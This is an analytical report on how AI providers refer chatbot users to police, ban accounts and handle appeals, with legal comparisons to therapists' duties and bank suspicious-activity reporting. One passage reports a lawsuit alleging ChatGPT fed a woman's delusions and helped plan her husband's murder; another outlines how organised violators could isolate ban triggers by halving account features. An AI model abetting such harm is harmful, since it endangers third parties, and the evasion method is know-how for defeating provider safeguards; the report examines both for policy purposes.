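The police can also ask for data in an emergency, and a provider can refuse. OpenAI received ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. These requests are separate from referrals, which OpenAI initiates.

Canada's federal privacy law for businesses also permits disclosure in an emergency that threatens somebody's life, health or security. A company that uses this exception must promptly notify the person whose information it disclosed in writing, if that person is alive. The EU's Digital Services Act goes further and requires a hosting service to inform the authorities if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, though it is debatable how far a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosting.

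Reporting users to the police is voluntary for American providers, with child abuse material as the main exception. A provider that learns of apparent child abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the national clearing house, though the law does not require providers to search for it. OpenAI explained in its figures for early 2025 that a report may include the material and information about the user and the child. NCMEC reviews the report and passes it to the police.

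OpenAI made 126,597 of these reports in the first half of 2026, or about 300 for every violence referral if both continued at a steady rate. One user can account for several reports, so the number of users reported is smaller. Of Anthropic's 15,079 reports in the same period, 12,614 came from hash matches with known files and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new material. Only 193 concerned other offences, such as grooming, or an imminent risk to a child.

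Mandatory reporting works fairly well here because the evidence is usually a file, and possessing or sending it is normally the crime. The provider doesn't have to predict what the user will do next, as it would under a duty to report planned violence.

### When a company's search becomes the state's

The Fourth Amendment can apply to a company's search of its own service if the company acts as an instrument of the government. American courts consider how far the government encouraged or took part in the search, and whether the company had its own reasons for searching. A provider that scans conversations to protect its users and its reputation is usually acting for itself, even if it later reports what it finds to the police.

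The police might also examine material that no one at the company has viewed. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled that officers needed a warrant to open email attachments that Google's software had matched to known abuse images, because no Google employee had looked at those attachments. Another appeals court had allowed a similar search in 2020. Under the *Wilson* ruling, human review protects both the user and the prosecution's case, because officers can more safely read without a warrant what a reviewer has already read.

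If a law forced providers to look for signs of violence, a defendant could argue that the scan was a government search without a warrant, and a court that agreed might exclude the evidence. A law that only required providers to report threats they had already found would be less vulnerable to this challenge, but providers could avoid the duty by looking less.

### The therapist's duty to warn

Supporters of mandatory referrals can point to the legal duties of therapists. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient had told a university therapist that he intended to kill a young woman. The therapist told the campus police, who questioned the patient and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her about two months later. California's supreme court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger must take reasonable care to protect the intended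 victim. Many other states have since adopted some version of this duty.

The analogy with therapists supports the idea that confidentiality should yield to a serious threat, but it is a weaker model for how a provider should identify one. A therapist has professional training, knows the patient and can ask what a remark meant, whereas a reviewer at OpenAI reads a stranger's words and usually can't ask anything without revealing the investigation. If the user names no victim, the provider also has nobody to warn.

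In *Tarasoff*, the police knew about the patient before the killing, which also suggests that a police report may not be enough. A provider that wants to protect a named victim may need to make sure somebody warns her, as the Florida officers did when they visited the man's former girlfriend.

### Lawsuits and proposed laws

The family of a victim critically wounded in Tumbler Ridge has sued OpenAI, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports that a new suit in November alleged that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and helped her plan his murder. No court appears to have decided whether an AI provider has a duty like the therapist's.

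In April 2026, Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University a year earlier (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*). The attack killed two people and injured six. After learning of the shooting, OpenAI found an account that it associated with the suspect and gave the information to the police (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The company denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from public sources.

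If courts punish providers for failing to report users, but rarely for reporting too many, providers will have a financial reason to report more users even when the evidence doesn't justify it.

The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit* tested four chatbots against six of the seven categories of harm in Bill C-34, Canada's proposed Safe Social Media Act, and obtained fully harmful content in 145 of 420 attempts. This result measures how well chatbots refuse dangerous requests, but it doesn't show when their operators should call the police. Canada's clearest gains on referrals so far are promises from OpenAI, which told the government in February that it would set up direct contacts with Canadian police and periodically reassess the thresholds its systems use to detect violence.

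### Should the threshold be lower?

The case for a lower threshold can be put as follows:

1. People who are planning violence often do not tell a chatbot the target, the means and the date.
2. The provider may be the only one who has seen the warning signs.
3. An unnecessary police visit does much less harm than a killing.
4. So providers should refer users on weaker evidence.

OpenAI accepted the first premise when it changed its criteria. The second will be true of some users, though the Florida man's former girlfriend already had threats from him on her phone. The conclusion depends mostly on the third premise and on how many unnecessary visits the police would make for each attack they prevented.

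A referral is worthwhile if pqH is greater than (1 − p)C, where p is the chance that a user would attack without a referral, q is the chance that a referral would prevent the attack, H is the harm of the attack and C is the harm of a mistaken referral. If 1 user in 100 would attack, and a referral would prevent half of those attacks, the attack has to be more than 198 times as bad as a mistaken referral. Most people would agree that a murder is that much worse than a short conversation with a police officer, but they might not agree if the mistake means 54 days in custody. If only 1 user in 10,000 would attack, the attack has to be about 20,000 times as bad as a mistaken referral.

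A lower threshold would mainly add less dangerous users, and because attackers are so rare, most of the people added would be harmless. Supporters can answer that police could check whether a user owns a gun or has threatened someone before, and then decide whether to visit. This is the best reply, because these checks use information that providers do not have. But they require police with enough time and training, and a local officer may take a report that begins with an AI company and the FBI more seriously than the evidence justifies.

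Opponents also argue that referrals can hurt the people they are meant to help. OpenAI told Canada's *Globe and Mail* that referring users too often could distress a young person if officers arrived unannounced. A user in a mental health crisis could suffer much worse harm in a confrontation with armed police. If people with violent thoughts stop confiding in chatbots, as 虎嗅网 warns they might, providers will lose both the warning signs and the chance to calm those users down.

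Providers have options other than doing nothing or calling the police. ChatGPT can direct users to a crisis line or encourage them to talk to someone they trust, and OpenAI already notifies parents in some cases of acute distress. A narrow, published rule for police referrals would also let users know that admitting to a disturbing thought is not enough to get them reported. These measures would not stop a determined attacker, so there is still a strong case for calling the police when someone names a victim, describes preparations or has already made threats elsewhere.

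When the evidence is weaker, it makes more sense to lower the threshold for a human investigation than for a police referral. Reviewers could look for a second account, read the AI's replies as well as the user's messages, and return to the case if the user's behaviour changed. That would intrude further on the privacy of users who turn out to be harmless, but it would not send the police to their homes.

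## Wrongful bans, notice and appeal

Most banned users lose the account and the work in it, and very few hear from the police. To get the account back, a user has to persuade the company that imposed the ban to reverse it. Whether an innocent user succeeds depends on the company's procedure as well as the facts.

### What due process would mean for a chatbot

Due process is the legal term for a fair procedure. For a private service, it means that the provider tells the user about the ban, gives its reasons, lets the user respond, has someone who did not make the original decision review the response, and corrects any mistake. The provider should combine the notice and the reasons in a statement of reasons, which sets out what it did to the account, under which rule and on what facts. Without the facts, a user with 5,000 messages has to guess which one to defend. If the provider has deleted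 the user's conversations by the time it reverses the ban, it can restore the account but not the conversations.

The US Constitution does not require OpenAI, Anthropic or Google to give banned users notice or an appeal. Its due process clauses bind the government, and a private company doesn't become part of the government just because millions of people depend on it. A federal appeals court applied this reasoning to YouTube in *Prager University v. Google* (2020), a free speech case. Banned users have to rely on their contract, consumer and data protection law, and the company's own policies.

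Constitutional cases are still useful for working out how much procedure a decision deserves. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits and argued that the government should have given him a hearing first. The Supreme Court weighed his interest in the benefits, the risk of error and the probable value of further safeguards, and the burden those safeguards would place on the government. It ruled against him, partly because he could have a full hearing afterwards and recover the missed payments. But before the payments stopped, he had been able to read the agency's provisional reasons, inspect his file and reply in writing, opportunities that few banned chatbot users get.

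The harm a ban does depends on what the user loses and how long the ban lasts. Someone who opened a free account yesterday loses almost nothing, while a developer may lose years of work and the tool they use to earn a living. Belo, the company whose staff Anthropic locked out in April, got its accounts back after 15 hours, but the owner of the Samsung television waited 11 days.

Appeal figures are a poor guide to the risk of error. In *Mathews*, the two sides cited reversal rates ranging from 3.3% of all decisions to 58.6% of one group of appealed decisions, and Anthropic's figures are open to similar dispute. It is easier to judge whether a safeguard would help, because a useful one adds information that the first decision lacked. For example, a contract authorising a security test could settle a case in minutes.

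Reviewing appeals seems manageable. Anthropic received 398,000 of them in the first half of 2026. At a quarter of an hour each, reading them would take 99,500 hours, or about 100 people working full time for six months. Giving every user a hearing before a ban would mean 11.4 million cases, which would take nearly 3,000 people at the same pace, and would also give fraudsters time to complete their fraud. For most bans, the *Mathews* test therefore favours a prompt and careful review afterwards. Warning the user first makes sense when the suspected harm is small and the user has a lot to lose.

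Danielle Citron, an American law professor, applied these ideas to software in *Technological Due Process* (2008). She studied government systems that decided who got benefits or could board a plane. In Colorado, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. Citron warned that officials tend to trust a computer's answer even when they are supposed to check it, and that many systems keep no record of the rules they apply. She proposed that systems keep one, and that officials who hear appeals explain in detail how far they relied on the computer.

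Citron also found a weakness in the *Mathews* test. The test compares the cost of a safeguard with its value in cases like the one at hand, but a software fault recurs in every case it affects, so an expensive investigation of one person's complaint may correct thousands of decisions.

### How bans go wrong

The best-documented wrongful bans came from a fault at OpenAI. On 5 June 2026, the company confirmed on its status page that an issue had caused it to suspend some accounts incorrectly. It restored them the same day, less than three hours after it began to investigate, according to Pulsetic's incident record, *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026). OpenAI did not disclose how many users it had suspended or what the issue was.

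The bulk repair may have missed some people. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, rvarella reported receiving a ban email on 5 June and then an apparently automated rejection of the appeal. OpenAI's support staff suggested appealing again, but rvarella replied that the system did not allow it. Staff then wrote that the appropriate team had reviewed the account, the outcome stood and they could give no further information. OpenAI may have had a separate, sound reason for this ban, but neither rvarella nor anyone else outside the company can tell.

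Madbaron (2026) made a similar complaint in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*. An OpenAI staff member thought the appeal might have been processed before the wider repair, and dated the mass suspension to 5 July, a month later than it happened. If a reviewer rejects an appeal before the company knows about a fault, the rejection is little evidence that the ban was justified, and the company should reopen the appeal without waiting for the user to ask.

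Users also describe a second wave of mistaken bans on 25 June. In *Paid ChatGPT Plus User Caught in June 25 False-Positive Ban Wave* (2026), a subscriber reports losing an account used for academic research and programming. For that day, however, OpenAI's *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026) confirms only mistaken subscription cancellations, which take away paid features and are much less serious than bans. The second wave of bans therefore remains unconfirmed.

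In other cases, the provider misreads what the user was doing. The television case is the clearest, because OpenAI called the ban a mistake. Most others rest only on the user's version of events. In *False Positive Account Deactivation*, a forum user suspects that OpenAI's system wrongly flagged administrative commands as an attack. This is plausible, since administrators and intruders type many of the same commands. But it is still a guess, and a user who guesses wrong will defend the wrong conversation in the appeal.

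A provider can also blame an account's owner for somebody else's activity. This may have happened to the company, described earlier, that suspected an outsider of stealing its OpenAI key. It may also have happened to a user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool. In *Appeal for lifting AG ToS ban* (2026), the suspended user writes that they do not use OpenCode, a rival tool, but found an OpenCode gateway connected to their account. An intruder could have connected it, or the user could have connected it and forgotten. Documented bans over shared logins are harder to find, perhaps because sharing breaks the rules and few people want to admit it.

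OpenAI may also temporarily suspend an account to protect its owner when it suspects an intruder. The owner needs to know which kind of suspension this is, because a user accused of misuse has to explain their conversations, while the victim of an intruder has to change passwords and replace keys.

Bans caused by wrongly linked accounts leave even less evidence. In *Account deactivated after 6 hours*, a user reports that OpenAI also deleted or locked another account created with the same domain. OpenAI may have linked the two through the domain, or each may have failed the same check on new accounts. No provider appears to have confirmed a wrongful ban of this kind, and users would struggle to prove one because the evidence against them includes an account they may never have heard of.

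A whole organisation can also lose access without learning why. Anthropic has not explained what triggered the suspensions at Belo and the agricultural technology firm, so it is unclear whether it suspended everyone over one employee's conduct. If it did, a message to the company's administrator might have resolved the matter while the others kept working.

### The complaints about Russian passports

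Claude users in Russia began reporting bans on 1 October 2026. According to The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026), they included Roman Maresov, who runs e-commerce at the Russian technology company Yandex, and a user who had paid 200 dollars a month for more than a year. Anthropic does not serve Russia, so the bans may well have been correct under its rules. The second user could still fairly complain that the company accepted a year of payments before banning the account.

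The complaints at the end of the month raise a harder problem because they came from Russians living outside Russia. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude. He said Anthropic suspended him immediately after he uploaded his Russian passport, two days after charging him for his subscription. Users with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia described similar problems.

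Anthropic had confirmed none of this when Meduza published its report. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) points out that nobody had independently verified that nationality alone caused the bans. The company might have asked for identification because it already suspected these users, for example after a connection from Russia, and their passports might then have strengthened that suspicion. The users would not have known they were under suspicion. People who passed the check also had less reason to post about it.

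Reports from Chinese passport holders make it less likely that accounts are banned for nationality alone. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*, some kept their accounts after checks involving a Chinese passport. One user reported passing a check on 31 October but losing the account after a second review on 12 November. A policy that took effect that day bases eligibility on where users are and who owns their company, and doesn't mention citizenship.

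A passport is weak evidence of a user's location, because it proves citizenship and many citizens live abroad. A visa, a lease or a local payslip would be more relevant. Some users told EconoTimes that when Anthropic asked for a second document, they could not change the document type they had selected. If so, they could not submit the evidence most likely to correct the mistake.

The notice may also have pointed users to the wrong rule. A user in Georgia published a letter, whose authenticity nobody has established, in which Anthropic wrote that its systems had found "a large number of signals" that violated its Usage Policy and that its team had confirmed the findings. The letter names no specific violation. If the real reason for the ban was location, an appeal that defended the user's conversations could not have succeeded.

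### What a banned user can do

OpenAI usually emails users it bans. It does not promise to give reasons, and users report that they often receive only a category. In *What is the logic behind the account suspension?*, OpenAI gave the reason as "cyber abuse", which the user denied. The user who suspected that administrative commands had caused the ban found no appeal link in the email, only a general instruction to contact the help centre.

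OpenAI's appeal form asks for the user's ID, the organisation's ID, relevant context, the dates of any suspected intrusion, and details of unauthorised card charges, including the billing postcode. These questions suit someone whose key was stolen. A user whose novel OpenAI mistook for a murder plan can respond only to the request for "context", and has no way to know which chapter to explain. OpenAI also warns that misusing the complaints process, for example with manifestly unfounded submissions, can lead to action. This may discourage users who don't know what they are accused of.

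OpenAI promises to answer appeals "as promptly as possible" but sets no deadline. The subscriber who complained about the 25 June wave appealed the next day and received a rejection on 1 July. They thought the rejection was automated, though a person could have read the case in those five days. Users have to request their data through OpenAI's privacy portal, as its staff told rvarella.

Banned Anthropic users can open the appeal form only while logged in to the banned account. This confirms that the appeal comes from the account's owner, but it shuts out anyone who has lost access to their email or whose login no longer works. Anthropic warns that replies are taking longer than usual and gives no estimate. It handles data better than OpenAI does because banned users can export or delete theirs themselves from the same screen as the appeal form. Anthropic may restrict the export, depending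 on the violation.

Anthropic's Safeguards team designs the detection systems, enforces the rules and considers appeals. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises that someone other than the person who confirmed the ban will decide the appeal. A different reviewer from the same team may still be reluctant to find fault with the team's system.

Google's procedure varies by product. The Antigravity user who found the OpenCode gateway submitted an appeal form and understood that Google would reactivate the account within 24 to 72 hours, but it was still suspended after 90 hours. In *Seeking help for an account suspension*, another user blames their suspension on connecting Antigravity to Anthropic's Claude Code and says they didn't know this could be a problem. Google may have applied its rules correctly in both cases, but a warning naming the forbidden connection would have let either user remove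 it.

Google allows only two appeals for some disabled accounts, according to No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources*, a campaign page that summarises Google's help documents. Google also lets the owners of some disabled accounts download their data. The page also says that in November 2025 Google announced it was resolving 99% of appeals about suspended advertising accounts within 24 hours. Advertising cases may be simpler than cases involving a long history of conversations, but Google can evidently answer appeals quickly when it assigns staff or software to them.

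| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons users report | A category such as "cyber abuse" | "Signals" that violate the Usage Policy | A breach of the terms (Antigravity) |
| How to appeal | Link in the email, or a web form | Form, while logged in to the banned account | Form linked from the product (Antigravity) |
| Who decides | "The relevant team" | Safeguards team | Not disclosed |
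| Time for a decision | No deadline | No deadline | 24 to 72 hours, as one Antigravity user understood it |
| Getting data back | Request through the privacy portal | Self-service export, sometimes restricted | Possible for some disabled accounts |

### What the contracts allow

If the appeal fails, the user can turn to the contract, which mostly favours the provider. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which cover most countries outside Europe, allow Anthropic to end access without notice if it "believes" the user has broken the terms. They could therefore permit a ban that Anthropic made by honest mistake. In the European Economic Area, Anthropic has to believe the breach was material, so a trivial one should not be enough.

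OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), for users outside Europe, allow a ban if OpenAI determines that the user broke the rules or that their use "could cause risk or harm". OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* require it to determine this "acting reasonably and objectively". A European court could therefore consider whether the evidence justified the ban, as well as whether OpenAI sincerely believed it did. In Europe, OpenAI also promises to make reasonable efforts to notify users before it terminates an account, so that they can export their data, unless it considers giving notice inappropriate, harmful or illegal.

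Anthropic gives no refund to a user it bans for breaking its terms. If it ends a subscription for another reason, it refunds the unused part, at least for subscriptions bought through its website. If Anthropic banned the Russian in New Zealand because of his citizenship, and no rule excludes Russians who live abroad, he has a good claim to a refund for nearly all of the month he had just paid for. He would first have to find out why Anthropic banned him. Payments to OpenAI outside Europe are non-refundable except where the law requires a refund.

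Compensation for lost work is harder to get. Outside Europe, Anthropic and OpenAI exclude liability for indirect losses as far as the law allows and cap the rest. Anthropic's cap is 100 dollars or the last six months' fees, whichever is greater. OpenAI's is the same, except that it counts the last 12 months' fees for the service. A subscriber who pays 20 dollars a month could recover at most 120 dollars from Anthropic or 240 from OpenAI, even if they lost a client because of the ban.

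OpenAI's American users must also take most disputes to a private arbitrator, unless they opt out within 30 days of opening the account, and they give up the right to sue as a group. They can still use small claims court. These rules suit a dispute about one person's messages better than a fault like the one on 5 June, which affected many people the same way. OpenAI allows arbitration in batches of up to 50 when at least 25 people with the same or similar lawyers bring similar claims within 90 days, so someone must first find enough people with similar claims.

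Users in Britain have a clearer way to challenge a suspension. Anthropic acknowledges in its British terms that they can claim for breach of contract if it suspends them in violation of those terms, and they can do so in a local court. Anthropic would then have to defend its reasons before a judge, though few people would go to court over a 20-dollar subscription.

### The European rule on automated decisions

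European users may also be able to insist on a human decision. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

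A ban on a paying customer probably counts as a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect under Article 22 of the GDPR. Europe's privacy regulators give the cancellation of a contract as an example of a legal effect in their guidelines on the article. A casual user of a free account has a weaker case, because they may be able to open an account with a competitor in a few minutes.

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a genuine human review would take a ban outside it. In its letter to the user in Georgia, Anthropic wrote that its team had reviewed the system's findings. A review doesn't count if the reviewer approves whatever the computer proposes. In 2023, the Amsterdam court of appeal found that the human involvement Uber described in cutting off drivers for suspected fraud was little more than symbolic. Users have reported that Anthropic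 banned them immediately after they uploaded a passport. Those bans may also have lacked meaningful human review, but a person could have reviewed the other evidence beforehand and left only the passport to be checked by machine.

A provider that bans millions of accounts could argue that it cannot perform its contracts without automation. Even if a regulator accepts this, a person has to be available when the user objects. An automated rejection of an appeal against an automated ban would therefore be very hard to defend. The rules are stricter if the decision relies on sensitive data such as health information.

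Britain relaxed its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Companies there can now fully automate more kinds of decisions, but they must still tell people about significant ones and let them respond, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. The EU's Digital Services Act separately gives users of the services it covers rights to reasons and appeals.

### Should reasons stay secret?

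Providers have a serious argument for explaining little:

1. A detailed reason reveals how the provider detected the violation.
2. Violators will use this knowledge to avoid detection next time.
3. Other people will suffer from the violations that follow.
4. So providers should keep their reasons secret.

How much a ban notice helps people evade enforcement depends on the kind of reason it gives. Naming the rule that was broken, such as the rule against fraud, reveals almost nothing, since the rule is public. Giving the dates of the conversations at issue points users to their own words. But a fraudster who learns that their card matches one on a banned account can buy a new card, and a user who learns a numerical threshold knows how far they can go. That is a good reason to withhold the card match and the threshold, but not the rule or the dates.

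Organised violators can also learn a lot without any explanation. Suppose a violator suspects that one of 64 features of its accounts, such as the browser, the card or a phrase in the prompt, leads to bans. It can change half the features on a new set of accounts, see whether they survive, and repeat the test on the half that must contain the cause. If bans follow quickly and reliably, six rounds will identify the feature, because halving 64 six times leaves one. An innocent person with one account cannot run this test, so withholding all reasons hurts that person more than the violator.

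A provider can make such experiments harder by delaying bans or varying their timing, as some game companies do with cheaters. But a delay also gives scammers more time with their victims, so it is a better response to model copying than to extortion.

The second premise is stronger for attackers who have divided a project into harmless-looking parts. If a provider lists the conversations that revealed the project, the attacker learns which parts to rewrite. The provider then has a good reason to withhold even the dates, at least until an investigation ends. An investigator who has told the police about a threat may have a similar reason to say nothing for a while. But these cases are a small share of bans, and providers can identify many of them in advance because their own specialists worked on them.

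Providers already publish some of the information that, on this argument, should stay secret. For example, Anthropic's reports on copying campaigns describe clues that exposed groups of accounts. The company may have judged that the benefit of warning other companies outweighed the help to its adversaries, and it could make the same kind of judgement about what to tell an individual user. It also has no general legal duty to stay silent, unlike a bank that has reported a customer.

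The argument also leaves out the harm to innocent people. rvarella asked how anyone can prove that they did not do something when they don't understand the accusation. Secrecy harms the provider too, because a user who knew which conversation had caused the ban could show the reviewer why the classifier was wrong about it, and perhaps about thousands of similar conversations.

### Partial remedies

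The easiest improvement would be for providers to give a more specific category. "Cyber abuse" covers both writing ransomware and bypassing the security on one's own television. With "suspected attempt to bypass a device's security", the television's owner would have known what to explain, and a criminal would have learned nothing new. For location bans, the provider could name the rule and list the documents that would prove residence. A category is less useful to someone whom the provider has linked to a stranger's account, but it would still help them to know that the ban rests on a link, even if the provider does not name the evidence for it.

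Graded penalties reduce the damage from wrong decisions when the provider is unsure. It could revoke a suspicious API key and leave the customer's other keys working, or turn off help with hacking for somebody who mainly uses the service to write letters. OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account?* directs users to the same appeal form as its page on deactivation, so users may be able to correct a misunderstanding before they lose anything. A warning is reasonable for a developer who has connected the wrong coding tool, but not for someone who is extorting a hospital, since it gives them time to finish.

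Every provider could make bans less severe by letting banned users read and export their old conversations. Violators would get no further help from the model, and innocent users could preserve what may be years of work. Anthropic restricts exports for some violations, which makes sense because a few archives contain instructions that the ban should stop people from using.

Outside reviewers could ease the conflict over secret evidence. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a dispute about an automated credit check, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company claiming trade secrets must show them to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. A reviewer of bans could likewise read the signals that linked two accounts and tell the user only whether they justified the ban. Because another stranger would be reading the user's conversations, the review should happen only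 at the user's request.

Independent review of every appeal would be slow and expensive, but it could begin with users who have lost paid accounts or whom the provider has accused of a serious crime. Sending 1% of Anthropic's appeals from the first half of 2026 to an outside reviewer would have meant about 4,000 cases. The reviewer would also need the power to reopen similar cases after finding a fault they share. Otherwise, people like Madbaron, whose appeals were rejected before the company understood its mistake, would have to discover that for themselves.

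## Comparison with banks' monitoring of transactions

Banks have for decades closed accounts because of patterns in customers' activity, and they face many of the same problems as AI providers. Most of the banks' alerts are false alarms, and innocent customers can lose an account without learning why. But banks work under detailed laws, and government agencies count the reports that banks file, so there is more evidence about what monitoring achieves in banking than in AI.

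### From opening an account to closing it

Suppose a woman opens an American bank account for a café that takes mostly cash. The bank has to verify her identity and, if the café is a company, find out who owns or controls it. It also asks how much cash she expects to deposit, so it knows what is normal for her. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau responsible for financial crime, estimates that businesses open about 5.46 million accounts a year (reported in Gayed, 2026, *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times*). In November 2026, FinCEN proposed that banks no longer repeat the ownership check each time an existing business customer opens another account.

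Software then compares her transactions with fixed rules and with the habits of similar customers. American banks must report every cash transaction above 10,000 dollars. Splitting deposits to avoid that report is called structuring, and it is a crime even if the money comes from a legal source. If she pays in 9,000 dollars every Friday, the software will probably raise an alert, the banking term for a flag, because the series looks suspicious even though each deposit is ordinary.

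An analyst reads the account's history and may ask the customer about the deposits. If she explains that her insurer covers only $10,000 of cash on the premises, the analyst may close the case.

A bank may have to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). The federal rule, eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, covers activity totaling at least 5,000 dollars if the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime, that the customer is evading the reporting rules, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. The bank has 30 days to file after first detecting the facts, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. If the crime is still going on, the bank must also telephone the police immediately.

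Filing a SAR does not oblige the bank to close the account. The bank can keep the customer and report again if the activity continues. Under guidance from the NCUA (2025), which regulates credit unions, the second report follows 120 days after the first. The American Banker opinion piece *Fincen is forcing banks to rethink some customer relationships* argues that banks long treated the report as the final step, and that FinCEN is now pushing them to decide when to act instead of continuing to monitor.

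The case of Carole Hinders, who ran a cash-only restaurant in Iowa, shows what can go wrong when a pattern of deposits is itself an offence. In 2013, the tax authorities seized about $33,000 from her because she had kept her deposits below $10,000. She said her mother had told her this saved the bank's staff paperwork. Nobody accused her of any other crime, and the government dropped the case the following year. In October 2025, regulators clarified that deposits near the limit do not by themselves require a suspicious activity report (SAR).

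### Duties, protection and secrecy

American banks have to monitor transactions. They need written controls, a compliance officer, staff training and independent testing of the whole programme, according to the legal history in a proposed rule from FinCEN (2026). No general American law requires an AI provider to have anyone test its bans.

The law also protects a bank and its staff from lawsuits for filing a report or for not telling the customer about it, so the café owner is unlikely to be compensated if the bank reports her by mistake. She is also unlikely to find out, because the bank is not allowed to disclose a SAR or anything that would reveal one. Even if a court orders it to produce the report in a private lawsuit, it must refuse and inform FinCEN. This secrecy keeps suspects from moving their money and protects the employees who report them, but it also prevents innocent people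 from correcting a report.

A bank must keep a suspicious activity report (SAR) and its supporting documents for five years after filing. AI providers usually delete ordinary conversations much sooner, although Anthropic can keep its classifier scores for flagged prompts in Slack for more than five years.

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets banks and other registered institutions share information with each other about suspected money laundering or terrorism. More than 7,200 institutions had registered in the 2025 fiscal year (FinCEN, *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026). About 65,480 SARs mentioned such sharing, up from 48,223 the year before (FinCEN, *Year in Review for FY 2024*), but still only about 1.4% of all SARs. In June 2026, FinCEN clarified what banks may share to stop scams. *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* (Pape, 2026) reports that the Bank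 Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, welcomed this but wants Congress to put the protection into law.

The EU and Britain also forbid banks from telling customers about a report, and differ from the United States mainly in what happens to the customer's money and account.

| | United States | Britain | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum amount for a report | 5,000 dollars for banks | None | None |
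| Can the bank make the payment? | Usually | Needs consent if it suspects the money is criminal | Usually has to report first and follow any instructions |
| Reasons for closing an account | No general duty | Specific reasons and 90 days' notice for newer contracts, with exceptions | Reasons and usually two months' notice for basic accounts, with exceptions |

A British bank that asks for consent may have to wait seven working days for an answer, and a refusal starts a further wait of 31 days, which a court can extend. During this time, the customer may be unable to pay the rent, and a bank employee who tells them the reason for the delay may be committing a crime. Since July 2025, a bank closing a suspicious account has been able to pay out up to 3,000 pounds without consent, up from 1,000 pounds.

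### How well the system works

FinCEN counted 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), by the consultancy Forvis Mazars, gives a total of 4.1 million for the calendar year. Banks and credit unions filed 2.19 million of those, and casinos, money transmitters and others filed the rest. The three-month difference between the fiscal and calendar years probably doesn't fully explain the gap between the two totals. OpenAI makes about 200 police referrals a quarter, a tiny number compared with either total.

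Nobody appears to publish an official count of false alerts. Companies that sell monitoring software often say that 90 to 95% of alerts are false, but they profit from making older systems look bad. The most useful figures come from a 2018 Bank Policy Institute report, which surveyed 19 institutions. Those institutions had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs). That suggests that around 96% of alerts led to no SAR, though the true share would be lower if several alerts contributed to the same SAR.

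The institute also asked banks how often the police followed up on their SARs. Among the banks that kept track, the median was 4%. The institute is a lobby group that wants lighter rules, so it has an interest in a low figure. The figure also leaves out every case in which an investigator read a SAR without contacting the bank. Europol, the EU's police agency, found in 2017 that about 10% of suspicious transaction reports in Europe led to further investigation.

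FinCEN's own figures look much better, partly because they measure something different. Of the cases that criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) opened in the 2025 fiscal year, 88.6% had a main subject who appeared in at least one bank report of some kind. Because this is a share of investigations, it doesn't show what share of reports were useful. Almost every investigation could involve a SAR even if investigators never opened most SARs. Only 11.7% of the IRS cases began with a bank report, and about nine in ten of those began with a SAR.

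FinCEN also reports how many SARs named subjects of FBI investigations in five programmes, including complex financial crime and terrorism. The counts add up to about 20,100, or 0.4% of the year's SARs. This understates how many reports were useful, because it covers only one agency and part of its work. In a survey of about 1,400 database users, 91% of those who search the database called the results valuable. FinCEN warns that a low response rate may make its surveys less useful. People who find the database useless may also be less likely to answer.

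None of these figures gives the precision of bank monitoring. A SAR records a suspicion, and for most reported customers investigators never establish whether they are guilty. An AI provider that published the same kinds of statistics could tell the public how many users it had reported, but not how many of those reports were justified.

### Why banks report too much

A bank that expects to be punished for missing a criminal, but not for reporting an innocent customer, has a reason to report almost anything doubtful. On average, the bank saves money by filing a report whenever the filing cost is less than the penalty for not reporting multiplied by the chance of incurring it. If a report costs $200 to file and the penalty is $1 million, filing saves money whenever that chance is above 1 in 5,000.

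The economist Előd Takáts developed this argument in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). In his model, raising fines too far makes reports less informative, because investigators can no longer tell which ones the banks consider suspicious. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in the 2025 fiscal year, nearly all of it on TD Bank.

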